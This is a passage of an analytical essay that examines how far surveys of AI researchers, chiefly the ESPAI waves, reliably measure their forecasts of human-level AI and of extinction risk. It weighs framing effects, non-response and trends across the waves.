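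But 7.6% underestimates how many respondents held an opinion. The AI Impacts FAQ lists the examples attached to each option in a similar question about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The top option, "a great deal", meant that the subject had been a particular interest; the next, "a lot", meant having thought enough to have one's own views; and the lowest, "very little", meant not remembering having thought about it at all. According to a table in the paper, 1,113 people, about 40% of respondents, chose one of the top two options on social impacts, and 621 chose one of the bottom two. However, people can have views on social impacts without having views on dates.

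Few respondents skipped questions for lack of an opinion. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it, and 90% answered even the most-skipped question, which was about the automation of AI researchers. Grace presents this as a strength because it limits bias from skipped questions. But a high answer rate can also mean that people answered without having an opinion, a problem studied in research on non-attitudes. In 1980, George Bishop and colleagues found that about a third of the people they questioned gave an opinion on a Public Affairs Act that did not exist.

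Some people also gave impossible answers. Of the 2,752 people whose milestone forecasts were checked in 2023, 206 gave probabilities that fell over time at least once. Grace and colleagues sensibly removed these answers, but this makes the remaining data look more considered than the full set was. They also suspect that some people misunderstood a question about how much slower AI progress would have been with half the funding, computing or other inputs, because unexpectedly many answered 0% or 100%.

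Another way of estimating the date gives more encouraging results. The survey asked people how long they had worked in their area of AI, and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. Grace and colleagues extrapolated each person's rate linearly and got a median of 19 years to human-level performance in the respondent's area. That is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. They caution that no particular number of areas has to reach human level before HLMI arrives. Still, these answers draw partly on what people have seen in their own careers, and their rough agreement with the HLMI date suggests that the date was not arbitrary.

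### A prompt that moved answers almost a millionfold

The most extreme framing effect comes from a study of the public. In *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), Ezra Karger and colleagues asked college graduates to estimate risks to humanity from AI. Grace and colleagues report that changing the prompt moved the answers by nearly six orders of magnitude, a shift that would turn 5% into roughly 1 in 20 million. In the version that produced the lower estimates, people first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X".

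If AI researchers are equally suggestible, the ESPAI's median of 5% for human extinction or a similar catastrophe means very little. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace gives several reasons to doubt this. Someone whose real estimate was 0.0001% but who felt she had to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents gave figures well above 5%, which are hard to explain as tiny estimates badly expressed. As far as she knows, the effect has appeared only once, and nobody has shown that the answers given after the examples are better. She also says that people who have thought a lot about the subject, and have presumably considered other unlikely events too, give similar or somewhat higher figures. In the paper, she and her colleagues also suggest that quantitative training may protect researchers from the effect.

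The first two replies are good answers to the claim that respondents mean a tiny number and write a larger one, but they don't help if respondents had no number in mind. People without an estimate have to get their sense of scale from the survey form, and percentages suggest a different scale from lightning deaths. Grace is right that neither prompt has a better claim to accuracy, but that would also be true if respondents had no estimate before they read the question.

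Dates seem less sensitive than small probabilities to how a question is asked. The largest framing effect on the ESPAI's dates is roughly a factor of four, and the two answer formats differ by a factor of two. Almost everyone has some sense of how long 20 or 50 years is, but few people have an intuition for the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million.

### What the defences establish

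AI Impacts tested its questions by having people take the survey while talking aloud about what the questions meant and how they were answering. This is good practice, and it can catch questions that people misread. But it doesn't show that people already had an answer, because a respondent can understand the definition of HLMI and still invent a date for it.

Randomly assigning respondents different wordings of a question shows how much the wording affects their answers, but it does not make those answers any firmer. It revealed that the dates researchers gave depended on the wording. Answers to some other questions depended on it less. In 2023, half the respondents to a question on how much society should prioritize AI safety research saw an extra example of such research, about bias in AI models, and their answers did not differ significantly from the others'. Researchers seem to have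 steadier views on this question than on dates.

The answers to the extinction questions are mixed evidence that respondents hold the beliefs they report. Grace stresses that four different wordings gave medians of 5% or 10%. One version asked about AI advances causing extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, and 47% of respondents gave it at least a 10% chance. Another asked about the same outcome resulting from human inability to control AI, and 51% gave that at least a 10% chance. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. The four-point difference could easily be chance, but respondents with a worked-out view should have given the narrower outcome the same probability or a lower one.

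Similar results across surveys don't show that individual researchers hold settled views. The HLMI date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. Converse's coin-tossers, who answer at random, would produce the same stability. So would researchers who each picked a number from the same familiar set (10 years, 20, 50, "not in my lifetime") and picked a different one each time. A stable group average shows that the mix of answers has not changed, but not whether any individual would answer the same way twice.

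Another defence compares respondents who have thought a lot about the subject with those who have not. When Grace looked only at respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, their median estimate of the risk of extinction or a similar catastrophe was still 5%. Those who had thought more gave a median of 9% on the same questions. The paper also has a table that suggests a much bigger difference, with 71% of those who had thought more giving extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, against 34% of those who had thought less. That table must contain an error, because the next one gives a median of 5% for the same outcome in both groups, which is impossible if 71% of one group answered above 10%. The error also makes the table's counts of the two groups less trustworthy.

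Grace uses the comparison to show that worried researchers did not raise the median by taking part more often, and it is good evidence for that. But it could either weaken or support the non-attitude objection. People who have barely considered AI risk may already share their colleagues' views, or 5% may just be the number people give when they mean "unlikely but not impossible", however much they have thought about it.

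Differences between groups of researchers are better evidence of real opinions, since random answers would not differ predictably by group. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, conducted in August and September 2025. The interviewees disagreed about timelines, and academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than people at the leading AI companies. In the ESPAI, researchers with a first degree from Asia have repeatedly expected HLMI sooner than others, and in 2023 the gap was 11 years. The recurring gap must have a lasting cause, though it could be a habit of answering such questions optimistically rather than a belief about HLMI.

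Converse also looked at whether people's opinions on different issues fit together, which he called constraint. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test on their 2019 data, checking whether researchers who expected human-level AI early also gave early dates for nearer milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a bestseller. They found no correlation. Each person dated only three milestones, so the test may have missed a weak correlation, and a researcher could consistently expect rapid progress on narrow tasks and slow progress on everything else. But the result doesn't support the idea that the dates come from a connected view of where AI is going.

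### The researchers who answered twice

The direct way to detect non-attitudes is to ask the same people again. Zhang and colleagues did this in 2019, and believed they were the first to do it for forecasts of AI progress. They wrote to all 352 respondents from the 2016 survey, received 84 replies, and could match 49 of those people to their earlier HLMI forecasts.

For these 49 people, the combined 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people the change was not statistically significant. The date also shifted in opposite directions in the two formats. Among the 27 people in the fixed-probabilities format, the median wait for a 50% chance fell from 47 years to 40, which puts the date slightly earlier. Among the 22 in the fixed-years format, the median chance of HLMI within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%, which implies a later date.

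These figures describe the group. Converse's test requires something else, namely how closely each person's second answer matched the first, and the comparisons that Zhang and colleagues report do not measure this for HLMI. Their data on narrower milestones give a glimpse of it, because for some milestones only one or two members of the panel answered in the fixed-probabilities format. The tables then reveal individual answers:

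| Milestone | People | Years to a 50% chance, 2016 | Years to a 50% chance, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best humans in the Putnam mathematics contest | 1 | 200 | 5 |
| Sort unfamiliar objects into classes | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Work out the equations governing a virtual world | 2 | 1 and 2 | 3 and 30 |
| Prove publishable theorems | 2 | 10 and 50 | 3.5 and 40 |
| Handle telephone banking | 2 | 10 and 30 | 10 and 50 |
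| Explain moves in computer games | 2 | 20 and 75 | 5 and 30 |

The answers on theorems and telephone banking could come from people with fairly steady views, but the one on the Putnam contest is hard to explain that way. Someone who went from 200 years to 5 between 2016 and 2019 probably had no firm view to begin with, even allowing for progress in AI. The 2019 question also asked when the milestone would be "achieved and made public" instead of when it would be feasible, which should push dates later, not earlier. These answers show that medians can stay stable while individual answers change greatly, though eight or ten answers about narrow tasks can't show how common such jumps are.

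The Forecasting Research Institute surveys its expert panel every month, so it is well placed to run the test properly by comparing each member's AGI date with the one that member gave at least a year earlier.

### Which results survive

The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists capturing what domain experts believe as a strength of surveys and framing effects as a weakness. How much framing effects undermine that strength depends on which survey result one wants to use.

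The surveys do not support an exact date. The 2023 figure of 2047 combines two question formats, one giving 2040 and the other 2057, and asking about occupations gives 2116. Adamczewski found that choices made in the analysis, such as the shape of the fitted curves, matter much less. The answers themselves change with the question, and no method of averaging will recover a precise belief that respondents did not hold. It would be fairer to say that researchers in 2023 thought human-level AI was decades away, with a real chance of its coming much sooner.

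The order in which respondents expect events stays consistent when the questions are of the same kind. In both 2016 and 2019, they expected AI to beat the best humans at the video game Angry Birds before reaching any other milestone, and in 2016 they put original mathematics last among the tasks. AI had still not won at Angry Birds when Zhang and colleagues published in 2022, which counts against the forecast's accuracy but not against its being a shared belief. Respondents also placed surgeons after HLMI, which shows that comparisons across different kinds of question are unsafe.

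The surveys can reliably show the direction of change if the wording stays the same, the shift is large and the different wordings agree. All three conditions were met between 2022 and 2023. Among people answering in the fixed-probabilities format, the average wait for HLMI, excluding the most extreme answers, fell by about 12 years, with a margin of error of 5 years. The wait for FAOL fell too. Even the longer of the two 2023 waits for HLMI, at 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI forecast moved one year earlier and the FAOL forecast moved 26 years later, so the survey gives no clear direction for those years. Answers that people construct on the spot can still show a real change, because what comes to mind when someone asks about HLMI has changed.

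The surveys' most reliable result is the share of researchers who think something possible, as long as nobody reads too much into the percentages. In 2017 Alexander often heard that no serious AI researcher saw any chance of human-level AI before 2050. The 2016 answers refuted this, since a few dozen respondents were certain that it would arrive by then. The claim could still be true only if practically all the answers that gave early dates, and not just many of them, reflected no real belief. Even if only the 7.6% of respondents who had thought a great deal about timing held real opinions in 2023, that would still be about 200 researchers. The Karger result is a reason not to quote the median risk of 5% as a number that researchers already had in mind.

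## Whose opinion the surveys measure

Even if every respondent held a settled view, the ESPAI would measure only the views of the people who answered it. To call the result the opinion of "the field", a reader has to decide who belongs to the field and assume that the people who answered resemble those who did not.

### Authors at six venues

Grace and colleagues use "AI authors" in the title of their report, a more exact term than "AI experts". For the 2023 wave, they found email addresses for 92% of about 21,800 authors. A doctoral student listed fifth of eight authors on a single paper got the same invitation as the professor who runs her laboratory, and their forecasts count equally.

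The HLMI date varies little with which of the six venues respondents had published at. Respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the only venues in the 2022 wave, differed from the rest by about three months. For FAOL the difference was about six years, but far fewer people answered that question. The six venues are fairly similar, however, since all mainly publish technical work. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objects that AI Impacts leaves out FAccT and AIES, which she considers the top venues for AI and ethics. The ESPAI also misses most economists and social scientists who study AI, and engineers who build large AI systems without writing papers about them.

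The most serious gap in a timeline survey is probably its coverage of staff at the frontier companies, which develop the most capable models. According to Portfolio, the team behind the fourth wave thinks these researchers are probably underweighted because their employers publish less and less at the six venues. Even with full coverage, their views would be diluted by those of the other authors. If 1,000 of 20,000 authors worked at frontier companies and expected HLMI 15 years sooner than everyone else, they would bring the average date forward by only about nine months.

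Equal weights are right for describing what authors at these venues think. Measuring what the builders of frontier systems expect would require a different survey, which might well produce earlier dates, given the divide between academics and company staff in the interviews by Field and colleagues. Of the 25 interviewees, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep AI systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. If they are right, the people missing from the ESPAI will base their forecasts on systems that most respondents have never seen.

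Interviews with company insiders can't fill this gap if the interviewees select themselves. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news article, describes videos that the nonprofit Palisade Research made with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One of them put the chance of human extinction at about half, and another at 10% or more. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and it acknowledges that those who agreed were mainly people with something to say and that safety team members are overrepresented.

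### Who answers

AI Impacts got answers from 17% of the people it contacted in 2022, 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. Grace and colleagues defend the 2022 and 2023 rates as normal for a large expert survey. They cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was only about 10%. This is a fair defense of how AI Impacts ran the survey, but it does not show that the respondents were typical of the people contacted, because a low response rate can make any survey's respondents unrepresentative.

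To find out how respondents differed from nonrespondents, the researchers looked up public information about random samples of 369 people who answered in 2023 and 589 who did not.

| Group | Participation | How the group's answers compare |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in industry | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Same median for extinction as academics (5%) |
| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad |
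| Researchers with 1,000 or more citations | 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee | About as likely as others to give extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance |
| Researchers from Asia | 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee | HLMI 11 years sooner; median for extinction 10%, against 5% in Europe and North America |

Low participation from industry widens the gap in coverage. Researchers at frontier companies are less likely to have published at the six venues, and those who have are probably less likely to reply. The medians for industry and academia match, but this is only mildly reassuring because "industry" combines the frontier companies with every other business whose staff publish research.

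Mitchell received an invitation and ignored it, as she generally does when strangers email asking her to do extra work. She suspects that such surveys attract junior people, who get less email, and people who are keen to be heard. The citation figure supports her suspicion about junior people, but seniority seems to matter little to the answers. Among all respondents, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. The share was 56% among those with more than 10,000 citations, though it fell to 48% among those who had worked in their current field for at least 20 years.

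Neither citations nor time in the field had a significant effect on when respondents expected HLMI. However, the groups compared had only 36 to 65 people each, so any difference that wasn't large could have gone undetected.

### What the checks can rule out

AI Impacts tried to keep people's opinions from affecting whether they took part. The 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so researchers who disliked talk of extinction had no obvious reason to delete it. They could still have recognized the organizers' names or followed the links to earlier surveys. In 2022, Grace tried invitations with different affiliations and logos, including the logo of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI. Response rates were similar, although she says in the AI Impacts FAQ that this was not a careful experiment.

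The vague wording protects the timeline results less than the risk results, because "the future of AI progress" describes the HLMI question well. A researcher who expects dramatic progress soon may find that topic more inviting than one who expects little change. If so, the headline date is too early as a measure of what authors believe.

Payment should reduce this problem, because $50 appeals to people who have no interest in the topic. AI Impacts first offered the money to 5% of its addresses and nothing to another 5%. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone. But $50 means more to a student than to a well-paid company researcher, which may be one reason people in industry were less likely to take part. Grace suggests paying some people much more than $50 and estimating the effect. If the extra money brought in people with different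 opinions, AI Impacts would have direct evidence of bias, which its other checks cannot provide.

Respondents to the 2023 survey did not leave in large numbers over its questions about extinction. Of the 3,270 people who opened it, 492 left without answering anything, and 95% of the rest reached the end. Those who left at the start could have seen at most three pages of questions, and only the third mentions extinction. Grace also calculates that the median would have stayed at 5% even in a pessimistic case where the least worried 5% of respondents quit and the least worried 5% of the remainder skipped the extinction question. The argument is weaker for 2022, when only 73% finished. Neither year's dropout figures cover the people who never opened the survey, of whom there were about 15,000 in 2023.

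Grace's better argument about those people is that even respondents who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%. But among people who have barely thought about the subject, those who accept the invitation may still differ from those who decline. A few researchers also decline on principle.

The comparison with non-respondents covers their careers but not their opinions about when HLMI will arrive. Two professors of the same age, in the same country and with the same number of citations could give dates 50 years apart, and the comparison would not show the difference.

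### How far the missing answers could move the results

Where a group is known to be underrepresented, analysts can correct for it by giving its members more weight. Researchers from Asia are the best case to try, because they differ from others both in how often they respond and in when they expect HLMI. (Grace and colleagues give the 84% response figure for people in Asia, while Grace's FAQ gives it for people who took their first degree there. The calculation uses the second description.)

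Of the 1,609 people whose HLMI forecasts the researchers sorted by region, 624 had a first degree from Asia, or 38.8%. If such people responded at 84% of the average rate, their share of everyone invited was

38.8% / 0.84 = 46.2%

They expected HLMI 11 years sooner than the others, so restoring them to their full share moves the date by about

(0.462 − 0.388) × 11 = 0.8 years

Correcting the share of Asian researchers in the sample would move the headline date from 2047 to about 2046. The figure is approximate because the ESPAI averages probabilities, not years, but the effect is clearly small. Grace points out that the correction also runs against the usual suspicion about the survey, since the corrected sample would expect AI sooner and consider it riskier. Correcting for the share of women would have even less effect, because only about one in ten of those invited were women.

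This correction assumes that the Asian researchers who stayed silent think like the ones who replied. If non-respondents differ from respondents within every group, reweighting the groups will not reveal it. With a 15% response rate, the average for everyone invited is

*M* = 0.15 × *R* + 0.85 × *N*

where *R* is the average among respondents and *N* is the average that non-respondents would have given. If non-respondents expect HLMI just one year later than respondents do, *M* moves by 0.85 years, slightly more than the entire correction for Asia. If they differ by 11 years, as much as the regions do, it moves by more than nine, to about 2038 or 2056. There is no particular reason to expect a difference that large, but the checks could not have detected it.

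The median for extremely bad outcomes is more fragile than it looks. It is 5% because 58% of respondents gave a figure of 5% or more. For the median among everyone invited to be at least 5%, half of them would have to do so, which requires

*N* = (50% − 0.15 × 58%) / 0.85 = 49%

If the share among non-respondents were below 49%, only nine points lower than among respondents, the true median would be under 5%.

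Some conclusions hold whatever the non-respondents believe. About 1,000 published researchers, 38% of those who answered this question, gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, which is enough to refute the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. But the responses don't show what the typical author believes, because the share of everyone invited who hold this view could be anywhere from about 6%, if no non-respondent agreed, to about 91%, if all of them did.

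### Other people, other questions

Surveys of other groups give some idea of how much the results depend on who is asked. For the largest, a team at University College London (UCL) wrote to people who had posted AI papers on the preprint server arXiv. Its results first appeared in *Visions, values, voices* (2025) and then in *What are AI researchers worried about?* by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026). That 2026 paper also summarizes a survey of members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which the association's presidential panel carried out for a 2025 report. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a poll of the audience at a Harvard book talk. A February 2026 poll covered leading figures in AI safety involved in the Summit on Existential Security.

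| Survey | Population | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, 2023 | Authors at six AI venues | 2,778 (15%) | Median of 5% for human extinction or a similar outcome |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 data | Authors of AI preprints | 4,260 analyzed (4%) | 3% named existential risk as their main worry |
| AAAI panel | AAAI members | 475 | 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI |
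| Field and colleagues, 2025 data | Mostly researchers working on AI that improves AI | 25 (14%) | 20 counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks |
| Summit on Existential Security, 2026 | Leaders in AI safety | 59 who agreed to publication | Half of the 50% dates for AGI fell between about 2032 and 2037 |
| Kestin and Soares, 2026 | Audience at a talk on extinction from AI | 89 (about half) | Median of 40–60% for human extinction or a similar outcome, before the talk |

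The UCL team and AI Impacts disagree about the response rate of the UCL survey. O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL sent 99,516 invitations. Recipients started 7,595 surveys and completed 5,318, and the team analyzed 4,260 after applying its consent requirement. The team divides surveys started by invitations sent and gets 7.6%. Grace, of AI Impacts, gives 4%, which matches the number analyzed. Neither figure is directly comparable with the ESPAI's 15%, which includes anyone who answered a question and excludes addresses that did not work. Dividing completed surveys by all emails sent gives about 5% for UCL and 13% for the ESPAI. The UCL team did not pay its respondents, so its survey probably relies more than the ESPAI on people who wanted to be heard.

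Its population is broader, however, and includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. Women made up 18% of its respondents. A larger sample does not correct for non-response, although survey organizers tend to advertise size. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls the fourth wave the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but both the UCL survey and the previous wave of the ESPAI had more respondents.

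The 3% who named existential risk were answering the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words. That result is compatible with the ESPAI's median of 5% for extinction, because a researcher who gives human extinction a 5% chance and thinks a flood of fake news is nearly certain could easily write "fake news". In an article on the result, Karanam, a member of the UCL team, asks *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* and answers that the survey suggests not, which goes further than the data allow.

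Responses depended heavily on the form of the question. When the UCL team offered a list of possible harms, 77% of respondents selected misinformation, as Tech Brew (2025) reports. Only about 9% named it in the open question, although it was one of the most common answers there. The 3% for existential risk excludes another 4% whose answers the team categorized as "alignment and control", meaning worries about whether AI will follow human values and stay under human control.

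People answer an open question with what comes to mind first, whereas a closed question records what they will endorse when prompted. The UCL result is therefore good evidence that extinction is not one of the first things most researchers think of, but it does not show that they consider it impossible. Nor does the ESPAI show that they worry about it a great deal.

O'Donovan and colleagues object that the ESPAI treats researchers as having privileged access to the future, and that asking them for probabilities hides their diversity and uncertainty. The first objection matters much less if the survey is read sociologically, because respondents then don't need to be right. The second seems only partly fair, since the ESPAI asks each person for a spread of dates. But AI Impacts still chooses which outcomes to ask about, and the UCL answers show that many researchers would have preferred to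 talk about something else.

The AAAI result does not necessarily conflict with the ESPAI. A researcher can doubt that bigger versions of today's systems will lead to AGI and still expect HLMI by 2047 if she thinks someone will find a better method by then.

Of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited to an interview, 25 accepted, almost the same response rate as the ESPAI's. But the interviewers sought out people who had already engaged with the subject. They found seven through searches for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, eight through related conference workshops, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts. This is a sensible way to collect arguments, but it cannot show what share of researchers accept them, so "20 of 25" does not mean 80% of the field.

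The Harvard poll had a far higher response rate than the ESPAI. Of about 180 people in the audience, 129 answered before the talk and 89 answered both before and after. But the poll is almost no evidence of what AI researchers believe, because the audience had come to hear Soares discuss his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers in any subject. Kestin and Soares name this self-selection as one likely reason for the gap between their median and the ESPAI's. They also asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, offered ranges instead of a blank box, and ran the poll more than two years later.

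Time is a weaker explanation for the early dates of the AI safety leaders. In the 2023 ESPAI, the middle half of the 50% dates ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120, with HLMI and FAOL answers combined. By December 2024 the HLMI date had come forward only to 2042. AGI did not mean exactly the same thing in the two surveys, but most of the difference probably comes from who answered. The leaders also agreed with one another far more closely than the ESPAI's authors did. People who attend the same meetings and read the same forecasts are likely to share errors as well as insights, so their agreement is worth less than 59 independent judgments would be. (The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel is a different population again.)

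Findings that recur across differently drawn samples deserve more trust than any single figure. In the 2023 ESPAI, 86% of respondents thought that AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, close to the 77% who selected misinformation in the UCL survey. In the same ESPAI wave, 64% gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, in which the largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits in AI.

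When surveys about the pace of AI development sample different populations, a difference in their results can easily be mistaken for a change of opinion. In 2023, 35% of ESPAI respondents said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping frontier development. Researchers may well have changed their minds in those three years, but the two surveys cannot establish this because they put different questions to different respondents.

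## Following changes in opinion from one survey to the next

Bathroom scales that read three kilograms too heavy still show correctly that someone has lost five. The ESPAI might record changes of opinion in the same way, even though its dates depend heavily on wording and come from a minority of the people invited. Call the published result of a wave *m*, the population's real average expectation *x*, and the error that the survey adds *b*. The change between two waves is then

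*m*₂ − *m*₁ = (*x*₂ − *x*₁) + (*b*₂ − *b*₁)

If the error is the same both times, the last bracket is zero and the published change equals the real one, however large the error is. To keep the error steady, AI Impacts has to ask the same kind of people the same questions and combine the answers in the same way. Even then, the error can drift if a different sort of person starts to reply. Readers also need to know when respondents answered, which can be long before the results come out.

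### Four waves, two ways of counting

Grace and colleagues give the dates for the first three waves, and Portfolio gives those for the fourth. Each wait is the number of years from the survey to the 50% date.

| Answers collected | HLMI date | Wait for HLMI | FAOL date | Wait for FAOL | FAOL wait ÷ HLMI wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 years | 2136 | 120 years | 2.7 |
| June–August 2022 | 2060 | 37 years | 2164 | 142 years | 3.8 |
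| October 2023 | 2047 | 24 years | 2116 | 93 years | 3.9 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 years | 2098 | 74 years | 4.1 |

Published figures for the same wave sometimes differ by a year or two. Grace and colleagues give the 2016 date for FAOL as 2136 in one place and 2138 in another. Portfolio puts the 2022 date for HLMI at 2059, probably because someone added 37 years to 2022 without allowing for the months. A one-year change, such as the one from 2061 to 2060, is therefore no bigger than the differences caused by rounding.

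The same answers can give different impressions when expressed as dates and as years from the survey. Two researchers could both claim not to have changed their minds between 2016 and 2024, one because she always says "2060" and the other because she always says "in 30 years". Yet the first one's forecast is eight years closer in 2024 than it was in 2016, and the second one's date has moved from 2046 to 2054.

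Whether a researcher should name a later date because HLMI has not yet arrived depends partly on the shape of her uncertainty. On the simplest gamma curve, the chance of HLMI arriving in the coming year never changes. If she said 45 years in 2016 and has since learned only that HLMI has not arrived, she should still say 45 years in 2022, moving her date from 2061 to 2067. A researcher who was nearly sure of a particular decade should keep her original date. The steady HLMI date between 2016 and 2022 could therefore mean that nothing had changed researchers' minds, or that they had come to expect HLMI several years sooner than their earlier views implied.

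Portfolio describes the whole series as a fall from 45 years to 18, a drop of 27 years. Eight of those years passed between the first wave and the fourth, so the forecast date moved 19 years earlier. Both numbers are correct, but a writer who wants the change to look dramatic will prefer 27.

The passage of time causes a subtler problem at the early end of the curve. Between 2016 and 2022, the 10% date for HLMI moved four years later, while the 50% date moved one year earlier. The fitted curve starts at zero on the day of the survey, so an early date tends to move later as it approaches without HLMI arriving. The same effect may partly explain why forecasts for most of the narrower tasks from 2016 also moved later, since those tasks are mainly near-term too. Over the shorter interval between 2022 and 2023, forecasts moved earlier for 21 of 32 tasks and later for 11, with an average change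 of one year earlier.

### Years or percentages

Between 2022 and 2023 the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date 48 years earlier. Katja Grace summed this up on the AI Impacts blog as a drop of "1-5 decades", a range so wide that it seems to leave the size of the change almost unknown.

Measured as a proportion of the wait, however, the two changes are nearly the same. The wait for HLMI fell from 37 years to 24, or by 35%, and the wait for FAOL fell from 142 years to 93, also 35%. Between the third and fourth waves the falls were 25% and 20%. This is what one would expect if the wording of the FAOL question stretches people's answers by a certain factor instead of adding a fixed number of years. If *m* = *k* × *x* and *k* stays the same, then

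*m*₂ / *m*₁ = *x*₂ / *x*₁

and the factor disappears from the ratio, but not from the difference. The two answer formats also differ by a factor, of about two. So "the expected wait fell by about a third" is a safer summary of 2022–23 than any number of years.

Comparing surveys gives no consistent trend for the earlier period. Between 2016 and 2022 the expected wait for HLMI fell by 18%, while the wait for FAOL rose by 18%. This may be due to chance, because the 2016 FAOL sample was small. AI Impacts lists 352 respondents for that year, and 259 of them answered the HLMI question, which leaves fewer than a hundred for FAOL. Or the wording may have affected people differently in the two years, in which case the error was not constant.

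The surveys also can't show how opinion moved between one wave and the next. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that asking similar questions at different times can capture how experts respond to events, such as the release of the language model GPT-3. That is true in principle, but GPT-3 came out in 2020, four years after one wave of the ESPAI and two years before the next. If researchers brought their dates forward in 2020 and pushed them back in 2021, the series would not show it. The later waves are much closer together, with the third beginning fourteen months after the second closed and the fourth coming about fourteen months after the third.

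### Were the questions and the people the same?

According to AI Impacts, almost all the questions in the 2023 survey were identical to those in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

AI Impacts expanded its survey from two venues to six just when the HLMI date fell sharply. If authors at the new venues had been much more optimistic, the date would have fallen even if nobody had changed their mind. But the old and new venues differed by only about three months for HLMI and six years for FAOL, far too little to explain shifts of 13 and 48 years.

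The people within each venue change too. Because the ESPAI draws a fresh sample each time, its average can move when researchers change their minds or when new researchers replace old ones. Suppose a field of 1,000 authors has an average wait of 40 years, and 300 of them leave. If 300 newcomers with an average wait of 20 years take their place, the average drops to

0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 20 = 34 years

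and nobody has changed their mind.

Turnover of this kind might explain much of the change between 2016 and 2022, but it can't explain the change between 2022 and 2023. Even if a third of the 2023 authors were new and the rest still had an average wait of 37 years, the newcomers would have had to put HLMI about two years in the past to bring the overall average down to 24. This calculation treats the published waits as simple averages, which they are not, but no reasonable correction would make turnover a sufficient explanation. Most of the change that year must have come from people who were already in the field.

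A panel would settle the matter more directly, but the one that Zhang and colleagues assembled in 2019 was too small to do so.

The ESPAI is also slow to include newcomers. The fourth wave, in December 2024, went to people who had published in 2023, as Portfolio explains. Someone whose first paper at one of the six venues appeared in 2024 was not invited, even if she had been working on language models for two years.

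AI Impacts lost almost a quarter of its replies to the fourth wave because it had invited those people by mistake, which is another reason to doubt that the waves are comparable. If earlier mailing lists contained similar mistakes that nobody removed, the 2023 and 2024 figures describe slightly different populations. This probably has only a small effect on the predicted dates unless the people invited by mistake had unusual views.

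### Chance and non-response

Two separate samples will differ a little by chance. Grace and colleagues tested whether chance could explain the differences between 2022 and 2023 with Yuen's test, which compares two averages after setting aside the most extreme answers in each group. They included only respondents who answered in the fixed-probabilities format. If opinion had not changed, samples would differ by at least this much about once in 10,000 tries for HLMI (*p* = .0001) and about once in 190 for FAOL (*p* = .0052).

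The five-year fall between 2023 and 2024 is closer to what chance could produce. The margin of error for the earlier comparison was five years. The margin for the later one should be roughly four because the 2024 sample was larger, assuming that the same share of people received the HLMI question and that they disagreed about as widely. A five-year fall would only slightly exceed that. The FAOL date also fell, which is some further evidence of a real change because different people answered that question.

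Falling response rates, from 17% in 2022 to 10% in 2024, look like a more serious threat to the series than they are. Suppose that respondents expect HLMI *d* years sooner than non-respondents. If a share *r* of those invited reply, the respondents' average will be too early by

(1 − *r*) × *d*

If *d* is 11 years in both waves, the error grows from 9.1 years to 9.9. That 0.8-year increase is small compared with the 18 years by which the HLMI date moved earlier between those waves. Non-response distorts the trend much only if *d* changes, for example because people excited by recent progress become more likely to respond and sceptics less likely. That could have happened after 2022 without showing up in AI Impacts' checks.

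### What other methods do to the dates

Changing how analysts combine the answers could also create a false trend. Adamczewski tested this in December 2024 by recalculating the 2023 results in many ways. Unlike the original, his preferred version pools the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, takes the median of the individual curves rather than their average, and uses curves that pass through all three of a respondent's points.

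| Method, applied to the 2023 answers | 20% date | 50% date | 80% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method, HLMI | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Original method, FAOL | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Adamczewski's method, HLMI and FAOL together | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

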